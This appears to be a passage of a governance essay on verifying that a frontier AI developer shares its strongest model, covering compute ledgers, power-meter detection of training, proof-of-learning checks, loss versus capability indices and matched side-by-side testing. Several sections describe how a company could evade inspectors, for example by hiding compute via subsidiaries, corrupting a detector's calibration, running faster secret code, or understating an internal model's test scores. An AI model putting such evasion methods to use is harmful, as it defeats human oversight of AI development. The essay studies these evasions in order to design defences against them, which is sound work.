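A registry of chips could begin with the sales records of the few companies that design them. Each entry would give a serial number, an owner and a location, and inspectors could visit data centres to check a random sample. Resales would leave gaps in the registry unless buyers had to report them. Sales records also wouldn't cover chips that a company designs for its own use, as Google does, so inspectors would need production figures from the factory that made them.

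When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider's bills are useful evidence because the developer didn't write them. The bills have to be detailed, because even a large training run can be a small share of a company's total spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on Northgate's chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent that quarter. An auditor who checked only the company's accounts would have little chance of noticing the run.

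Chips that the developer had arranged for someone else to rent would be harder still to find. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, Northgate would need about 32,000 chips, or 0.16% of the world's stock. It could rent them through a subsidiary or a friendly contractor. A ledger that covered only Northgate's own chips would balance and still miss N5. To prevent this, the rule would have to require cloud companies to identify their large customers and the people behind them.

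Satellite images can reveal a large, new, undeclared data centre by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. They are much less useful for detecting a tenant in an existing data centre, because a photograph of the roof doesn't show whose work is running inside. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, those 32,000 chips would draw some 45 megawatts, which could be one hall of a big commercial site. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images as a supplement to their six layers, less robust than those layers.

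### Sorting the work

Once inspectors know which chips exist, they need to know what the chips were used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an unusually concrete design for recording this. The design is meant to let companies prove that they are slowing down AI research, but most of it would also work for verifying that a developer shares its most capable model.

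Each company would keep a database that records who started each job, the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, the entry would also point to the code and data, and to any jobs or AI agents the job launched. For jobs that run a finished model, it would name the model. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check the totals.

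In one hypothetical disclosure, research that improves AI capabilities takes 64% of the company's computing power, serving customers takes 19%, and screening for misuse takes 4%. Another 4% goes to other research, 2% to customer traffic that the company later uses for training, and 7% to idle chips. The idle share alone is nearly enough to cover N5. Some chips are idle for good reasons, such as being spares or newly installed, so an auditor could not treat idle time as suspicious in itself.

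Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% under strong pressure, though this is their judgement and has not been tested. Two of the attacks they worry about most are the use of outside computing power and the deliberate misclassification of research, and a company can drift into both without anyone telling an outright lie. They suggest that disclosures should explicitly deny these practices and carry legal liability, to give chief executives a reason to check their staff. A group inside the company could still deceive its leaders.

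Sorting research by purpose is difficult. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect definition and prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. A duty to share needs a simpler distinction, because the inspector mainly has to know whether a job changed a model's weights and which model staff were using. Software can determine both from the logs without knowing the purpose of the research. A safety experiment that happened to produce a stronger model would therefore still count as training.

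The record of which model staff use could be especially valuable. Dean and Larsen's sample entries include models called "m5" and "m6-preview", and a real entry like the second would prompt an inspector to ask whether outsiders had the newer model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes three checks for enforcing rules that delay a company's internal use of new models, and a duty to share needs the same checks. Auditors would have to separate internal work from customer work, confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model, and account for every chip, since the company could otherwise run the model on chips the auditors had not counted.

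Companies have begun to publish parts of such a record. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate computing power, and included a snapshot of the company's own allocation. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An inspector could not use these figures to look for a missing run, because they give shares of the research total but not the number of chips behind it. They do suggest that a large developer can sort its own jobs well enough to report such shares.

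### What a power meter can detect

An inspector who doubts the company's logs can measure the electricity its chips use. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls with each round, about once a second. Serving customers produces a more irregular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

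Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a single meter for a whole data centre could detect the rhythm of AI training in its power use. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they borrowed a method for tracking drifting signals from sonar and gravitational-wave research. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation. A day contains 288 such observations, so reporting each one separately would still produce about three false alarms a day.

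They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per round succeeded, concealing training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used this trick, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the trick also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

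If that penalty also applied to large models, avoiding the meter would increase the computing power Northgate needs for its hidden run from 10²⁶ FLOP to between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10²⁶. That is 15% to 29% of its yearly capacity, too much to hide within a 10% accounting error.

These results, however, come from simulated power readings, and the simulation tested whether an operator's switch from serving customers to training could be detected. An AI developer has plenty of legitimate training to declare. If Northgate trained N5 in a building where it was supposed to be training N4, the meter would detect only training, which the inspector already expected. Power readings are most useful at sites where the company says it only serves customers or leaves chips idle.

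Sensors on individual chips give much more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector was trained to recognize only the declared work, in this case serving a model or sitting idle, and to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, with a median delay of three seconds.

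A detector that learns the declared work does not need to anticipate every trick. This matters because a detector trained on examples of cheating may miss a trick it has not seen. Kimpson reports that two earlier detectors distinguished training from other work with 97% and 98% accuracy, but that some disguised training cut their detection rates to between 43% and 88%. A second test in one of those studies restored detection to at least 98%.

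Setting a detector's alarm threshold from a recording of declared work gives the company a chance to corrupt that recording. Kimpson's detector failed to detect one form of hidden training after 18 windows (90 seconds) of training were mixed into the 340 used to set its threshold. It raised no alarms on ordinary work afterwards, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Testing it with an openly declared training job would not have exposed the problem either, because it still flagged jobs like that. Inspectors would have to control what ran on the chip while they made the recording.

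Scale is another problem. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to sample chips or combine many readings. The model in the experiment also had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, so these results are weak evidence about a run spread over thousands. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. That seems right for the chip sensors, and the facility meter still needs a trial in a real data centre.

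### Repeating a sample of the training

Suppose Northgate logs N5's computing time as part of N4's training. Every chip-hour is then accounted for in the log, and the power meter detects training where Northgate declared it. The inspector has to find out whether N4's training needed that much computing time.

If N4 has 400 billion active weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, the formula gives a rough estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP for its training. If Northgate claims it used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining, about half is unexplained. Failed runs and restarts could account for some of that, and Northgate should be able to produce records of these.

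A more exact check is to repeat part of the training. Shavit's proposal includes a version of *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The company saves regular checkpoints along with the code, the training data in order, and any random numbers the software used. The inspector picks a stretch of training at random, loads the checkpoint from its start and repeats the steps on a trusted computer. The result should closely match the company's next checkpoint, but it may not match exactly because chips round numbers and can add them in a different order each time.

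The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the logged training. If a fraction *f* of the logged stretches is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If Northgate invented 8% of its training log to hide the computing power it used for N5, 36 checks would give the inspector a 95% chance of catching it. Inspectors could also regenerate a sample of the answers that customers received, though this mainly helps prove which weights a company is serving.

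Instead of inventing stretches, a clever company could write two versions of its training code, one slow and one fast, that produce the same weights. It would log the slow version, run the fast one and use the time it saved to train N5. The inspector would repeat the logged steps, get the right checkpoint and find nothing false. To catch this, the inspector would need to know how fast the work could have run with the best available code. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among unsolved problems, along with detecting code and data that a company has designed to fool the repeat test. Rival developers would probably be the best judges of whether a program is suspiciously slow.

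### Strong models from small runs

All of this assumes that a model worth hiding needs a large training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a strong reason to doubt this in a post on X on 4 December 2026. McCandlish wrote that people overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, and that most of the Claude models it had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

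The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the reasoning behind the post in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. As AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up further without larger training runs. McCandlish also said that releasing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, since developers normally keep such figures secret. Some American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic wants regulators to lower it to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

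Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a stronger prediction the same day. As 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research. But he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data.

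The word "most" allows exceptions, which may include the models that matter here. Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement. He supposes that the first Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. A company would then still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, and more to match Fable 5.2. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but they show why the disclosure weakens the ledger without making it useless. Another commenter concluded, more pessimistically, that secret projects are easier than designers of AI treaties had assumed.

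Secret algorithms make it harder for an inspector to decide how small a discrepancy is worth investigating. If Northgate has secretly found a method three times as efficient, it can match N5 with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.6% of its yearly capacity. It could also train the model in ninety days on about 11,000 rented chips instead of 32,000. The inspector would be looking for a run large enough to produce N5 with publicly known methods, and could miss the smaller one.

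Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because it can greatly improve a model that the company has already declared. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and improved its models for eighteen months through post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If so, an inspector who assumed that the largest training run had produced the strongest model would have picked GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5.

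Reinforcement learning may also be harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. Under Dean and Larsen's design, those attempts count as internal use of a model rather than as training. Kimpson's recordings included ordinary training and fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, so the 99.9% detection rate may not apply to it.

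Distillation needs even less computation. Training a model with 50 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output takes about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.1% of Northgate's computation for the year, plus the computation needed to generate the text. A small model like this would usually be weaker than the one it learned from, so Northgate would have little reason to hide it if the stronger model was already public. It would be more worrying if Northgate distilled a rival's model and then improved the result with its own methods, because the original training run would appear only in the rival's ledger.

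### Which hidden models would turn up

The table takes the capacity of 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the worked example and shows what would happen if Northgate left all the work on a hidden model out of its ledger. The figure for extra reinforcement learning is an assumption, and the amount could be much larger.

| Hidden model | Computation (FLOP) | Share of Northgate's year | Larger than the ledger's error? |
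|---|---|---|---|
| Three times N5's training | 3 × 10²⁶ | 24% | Yes, even with a 10% error |
| N5 | 10²⁶ | 8% | With a 6% error, but not 10% |
| N5's equal, with secret methods three times as efficient | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6% | No |
| N4 with extra reinforcement learning | 10²⁵ | 0.8% | No |
| Small distilled model | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.1% | No |

For a company with two million chips, even the largest of these training runs would be only about 1.2% of the total. A search for missing computation would therefore probably miss one ordinary run that a large developer hid among many, though it would catch a secret run much larger than the developer's computing budget could easily absorb.

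The ledger is more useful for work that the company does declare. Northgate may have logged every hour of N5's training and left N5 off its list of models only because it considers N5 unfinished. In that case the ledger contains a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that matches no declared model, and the inspector can ask for the run's latest checkpoint. A rule could require companies to name the model produced by each large training job and by each long run of reinforcement learning on an older model. Companies could not easily claim to lack this information, because their engineers need it to manage the work.

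The same record could expose N5 once Northgate's engineers began to rely on it. A company that uses a model to automate its research may run thousands of copies all day, and hiding this would require mislabeling a great deal of internal work. Private use by a few people is much easier to hide. Generating each token takes about two operations per active weight, so if Northgate's directors used N5 to produce a billion tokens a day for a year, they would use about 0.02% of the company's capacity.

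## Training loss and capability indices as ways to rank a firm's models

If an inspector finds N5's latest checkpoint through Northgate's training records, someone still has to decide whether N5 is stronger than N4. Developers can compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, or by a capability index, which combines a finished model's results on many tests. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures that covered unreleased models, so outsiders can compare how the two measures rank real public and internal models.

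### Loss and perplexity

To measure loss, a tester runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the tokens,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short test text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, 1.15, is the loss, and the perplexity is *e*^1.15, or about 3.2. The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order. Some developers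 report "log-perplexity", which is the loss.

Loss also depends on how a model's software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 40 for each. If one model splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses are 2.0 and 1.6. The second looks better only because the same total is divided by more tokens. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparing models with different vocabularies for this reason. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the problem, giving 0.4 for both models.

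### Capability indices

A simple average of test scores is a poor way to rank finished models, because some tests are much harder than others and few models take all of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, avoids this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Its basic formula is

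expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. Software searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

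The size of a point on a capability index is arbitrary, and the scores are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty range of 151.54 to 158.38.

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the AECI puts the company's internal tests on the same scale as public ones. Private tests are less likely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders can't recalculate a score that depends on them. AECI scores can also differ from Epoch's. A commenter replying to Lifland (2026) in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* notes that Epoch gives Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, 173 points, while Anthropic gives it 179.4.

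### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

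OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase that was kept out of their training data. 机器之心 reports that its latest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. How big a lead this gap of 0.029 represents depends on how fast OpenAI's loss normally falls. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The internal model was therefore about ten weeks ahead of the public one at the newer rate, compared with sixteen months at the older rate.

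According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expected further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss of OpenAI's internal model is about halfway between that of GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.70.

The curve may not be entirely reliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blog doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out text.

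### Anthropic's three internal models

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He also added AECI scores and included three internal models, dated August, September and November. The table, ordered by AECI, gives the figures that 机器之心 took from his charts.

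| Model | Available to the public? | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August internal model | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| September internal model | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November internal model | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2 came out in November, so by Anthropic's own figures it was already weaker than a model the company had in September. Kaplan also confirmed that the model with the lowest loss was the strongest one Anthropic was using internally. His statement is close to a declaration of completeness, though it doesn't cover models or checkpoints that Anthropic had trained but wasn't using.

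The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 by 4.7 points, and Fable 5.2 added another 4.8. Lifland compares the gap to the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's best public score rose by 9.5 points between June and November, or about 1.9 a month, so the internal lead equals roughly three and a half months of recent progress, within the three to six months guessed in June in the LessWrong post on access. A commenter observed that the new model was roughly on trend, so the gap seems to come from a normal delay during fast progress rather than an unusual breakthrough.

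The item response formula gives an idea of how such a gap affects test scores. If a test has a slope *a* of 0.1 per point, a value chosen only for illustration, a lead of 6.9 points doubles the odds of success, because *e*^0.69 is about 2. If Fable 5.2 scored 50% on that test, the internal model would score about 67%. On an easier test with the same slope, where Fable 5.2 scored 90%, the internal model would score about 95%, so the same lead can look small.

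The gap is about as wide as the whole uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic probably gave both Claude models much the same tests, which would make the difference between them more certain than either score. But changes in method also affect scores. According to a commenter on Lifland's post, the system card for Mythos 5.2 lists it at 177.12 points, which differs from Fable 5.2's score by 2.3 points, a third of the internal model's lead. If Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same model weights, as the version 5 pair did, that difference may come from weighting the tests differently.

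Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration. A customer who uses Fable 5.2 with ordinary tools and safeguards may therefore get a version that would score below 179.4, and the gap between what outsiders and staff can use could be larger than 6.9 points. An index score for a set of weights is weak evidence of parity unless the tester also measures the version that outsiders receive.

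### How loss can rank models wrongly

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. He illustrated this with OpenAI's models, combining their published losses with Anthropic's AECI scores. 机器之心 reports all the figures, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same AECI scores.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
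| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had been required to give outsiders its model with the lowest loss, it could have given them GPT-4.5 and withheld o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss also could not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1, although their scores differed by 15.5 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

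Anthropic's recent models show a smaller reversal. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower on the AECI. Its loss was also nearly the same as that of Fable 5.2, which scored 3.6 points higher. One plausible reason is that the August model had less post-training, or an earlier version of it. The November model still ranks first among Anthropic's models by both measures.

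Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve over time in ways that loss doesn't measure. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from that loss and the finished model's release date. At equal loss, models gained 6.9 ECI points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which was 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved overall.

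Anthropic's internal lead also happens to be 6.9 points. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models. If it does, two models with the same loss but released a year apart could differ by 6.9 points, and an inspector who measured only loss would call them equal. The largest developers may also gain more from post-training than the makers of open models do, in which case measuring only loss would miss a larger difference.

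The relationship between loss and capability also seems to change. OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in 2026, but growth in its models' ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR offered in a lightly reviewed note on 5 December. Some models may make better use of a long output than others, so a model that predicts text very well might gain less from extra reasoning than another model does. If this hypothesis is right, no fixed formula can convert a gap in loss into a gap in capability.

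Loss still has an advantage for unfinished models. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, when the model may do badly on tests because it can't yet follow instructions or use tools. Suppose N5 scores 171 on an index and N4 scores 172, but N5 has a much lower loss. Northgate could truthfully say that N4 was its most capable model that day. The inspector could infer from the loss that N5 was likely to overtake N4, perhaps within weeks, and that another test was due soon.

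### From pacing development to checking a duty to share

Pachocki and Kaplan both proposed ways to slow AI development until safety work catches up. Their proposals need a measure that is comparable across companies, but neither of them has provided one. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and Anthropic measured it on its own data. The losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Fable 5.2 therefore do not show that Fable 5.2 predicts text three times as well.

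An inspector checking a duty to share compares models from one company, so Northgate's loss figures need not be comparable with OpenAI's. Northgate only has to test N4 and N5 on the same text and correct for any change in how the models split it into tokens. The choice of text may matter less than one might expect. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and miscellaneous text, though individual datasets within those groups did not always agree so closely. This partly answers Ord's objection that OpenAI's code data could make newer models look better than they are, because developers train them more heavily on code.

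Kaplan's argument about gaming carries over only partly. He points out that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Developers normally reduce the size of the weight adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could, for example, change that schedule and make up the difference in post-training. It could also add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can do anything except write the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on normal text is infinite.

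These tricks cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a general capability index is harder to game, since a company that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This is a good argument for models on sale, but it is much weaker for an internal model, which has no customers. Northgate could test N5 with no tools and little reasoning time, report a low score, and still let its engineers use N5 at full strength.

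A company that wants to evade a duty to share can inflate the scores of its weaker model as well as lower those of its stronger one. Northgate could train N4 on the test questions, or on the text used to measure loss, until N4's results matched N5's. Under a limit on development, every developer would want its models to look weak, but under a duty to share the inspector also has to guard against scores that are too high.

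Kaplan also warned that limits on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A duty to share based on training loss would similarly push them to do reinforcement learning in secret. Northgate could share its best pretrained model, put most of its effort into private reinforcement learning on a copy, and still comply, however much more capable the copy became.

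As a remedy, he proposed tracking loss alongside an index of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss and the index are the most useful of these for ranking models under a duty to share. He also supports a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait some days after training a new top model before using it to improve AI. The pause would give an inspector time to test the model before staff gained any advantage from it.

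### A protocol for ranking the models

An inspector would need test material that Northgate had never seen. To measure loss, the inspector could use text written after the models' training data ends, as Ivanov did with his 19 models. Northgate should record a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint before the inspector chooses the text, so that it can't adjust a model afterwards. For an index, the inspector could use new test questions. Northgate could copy any material that passed through its computers, so the inspector would have to replace the material after each round or run the tests on a machine that Northgate couldn't read.

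The sample must also be large enough to detect a small difference in loss. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 0.5. On 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005. The gap of 0.012 between Anthropic's November model and Fable 5.2 would then be only 2.4 standard errors, while on a million tokens it would be 24. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so a real test would need more text.

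The inspector also needs a full list of checkpoints, because even a perfect measure can rank only the models it is applied to. The compute ledger can supply much of the list if it names the model that each large training job produced. The list should include every version the company made from a pretrained model, since GPT-4o and o1 would otherwise appear as one entry. Testing a random selection of older checkpoints would help detect tampering. Loss usually falls fairly smoothly during pretraining, so if the final checkpoint's loss is well above the curve, the company should have to explain why.

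Finally, someone outside the company's control has to measure the models. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their own data, ran their own tests and decided which models to put on their charts. METR has used Anthropic's internal data to estimate its rate of progress, which shows that an outsider can work with such records. To verify a duty to share, the outside evaluator should choose the tools and computing budget for each model, and should check the company's logs to see how staff use it. For example, if Northgate's engineers give N5 fifty attempts at each problem, a score based on one attempt is too low to reflect how well it performs for them.

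The rule would still have to specify how large a gap counts as a breach. With a margin of zero, companies would be punished for measurement noise. A margin of three AECI points would avoid many false accusations, but at Anthropic's recent pace of improvement it would let a company keep a lead of about seven weeks.

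## Testing the internal and the shared model side by side

A rule that allows a small capability gap between the model staff use and the one outsiders use is only useful if someone can measure that gap. An inspector can do this by giving both models the same tasks under the same conditions and counting how often each succeeds. Published scores are a poor guide because companies often test their models with better tools and fewer limits than customers have.

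Developers already compare models to check whether a new one is weaker than one they have judged safe to release. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes this practice, recommends using consistent prompts, choosing tests that the best models have not yet mastered, and distinguishing a model that can't answer from one that refuses to. Tests used to enforce a duty to share need the same care, along with precautions against a company that wants the two models to appear equal.

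### A matched test

Suppose the inspector has found N5 and wants to compare it with N4. Before testing, the inspector records fingerprints of both models' weights and writes down the tasks, the scoring rule and the largest gap the law allows. Otherwise either side could see the results and then pick the analysis that suits it.

The tasks should be new, secret and drawn from the fields that the sharing rule covers. Keeping them secret is difficult because any task given to a model on Northgate's servers must be sent to those servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, had this problem with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to expose its private questions.

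Both models get the same instructions, tools, token budget and number of attempts. If they split text into tokens differently, the inspector should set the budget in characters instead. Even identical tools can favor one model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from software such as Claude Code and Codex, which connects a model to files and other programs, rather than from better models. Tools built around N4 might suit N5 badly, so the inspector could test both models twice, once with standard tools and once with the tools Northgate's engineers use for N5.

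The inspector shuffles the tasks and gives each one to both models at about the same time. If N5 did all its tasks on Monday and N4 did them on Friday, engineers could spend the week preparing N4 for questions they had already seen. Graders should know the models only as A and B. The inspector should reach N4 through an ordinary customer account so that Northgate can't relax its limits for the test.

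Testing both models under equal conditions does not measure the advantage that Northgate's staff get from making fifty attempts at a problem when outsiders make one, so the inspector has to look for that advantage in the usage records.

### Running the test with and without safeguards

The inspector runs the whole test under two conditions. In one, each model has its normal safeguards, meaning whatever limits its real users face. For N5 these are the limits on staff, which may be very light. In the other, neither model has any safeguards. Northgate's results might look like this:

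| | N5 (internal) | N4 (shared) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal safeguards | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| No safeguards | 70% | 64% | 6 points |

With safeguards on, the N4 that outsiders use scores 17 points below the N5 that staff use. Without safeguards the gap is 6 points, so about 6 of the 17 come from N4's weaker weights. The other 11 come from N4's tighter safeguards, which lower its score by 12 points, while N5's lower its score by only one. Northgate could remove those 11 points by giving trusted recipients a less restricted N4. It would have to share N5 or improve N4 to remove the other 6.

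The gap between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, comes entirely from safeguards, because the two models have the same weights. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. The gap was small where the safeguards did not trigger and large in cybersecurity, where Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8. An average over all fields would have hidden most of that difference, so the inspector should report the gap for each field separately.

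This design could also have revealed the hidden limits that Anthropic first put on Fable's help with AI development. They would have appeared only in the runs with normal safeguards, as weaker answers without refusals. But Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A random sample of 470 requests would contain 0.14 affected requests on average, so it would very likely miss them. The inspector therefore has to concentrate on fields where a company has a reason to hold outsiders back.

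Some refusals are built into the model's weights, so the company has to help remove safeguards by supplying another version of the model. METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lists access to both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Two such versions may differ in more than their safeguards. One way for the inspector to check is to compare their scores on tasks that never trigger a safeguard, which should be about the same.

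### How many tasks the test needs

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so small differences in score can be luck. Suppose N4's true success rate is 60% and N5's is 65%. The inspector wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equal models (5% significance) and an 80% chance of noticing this one (80% power). If the models attempt separate samples of tasks, the number each needs is

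*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

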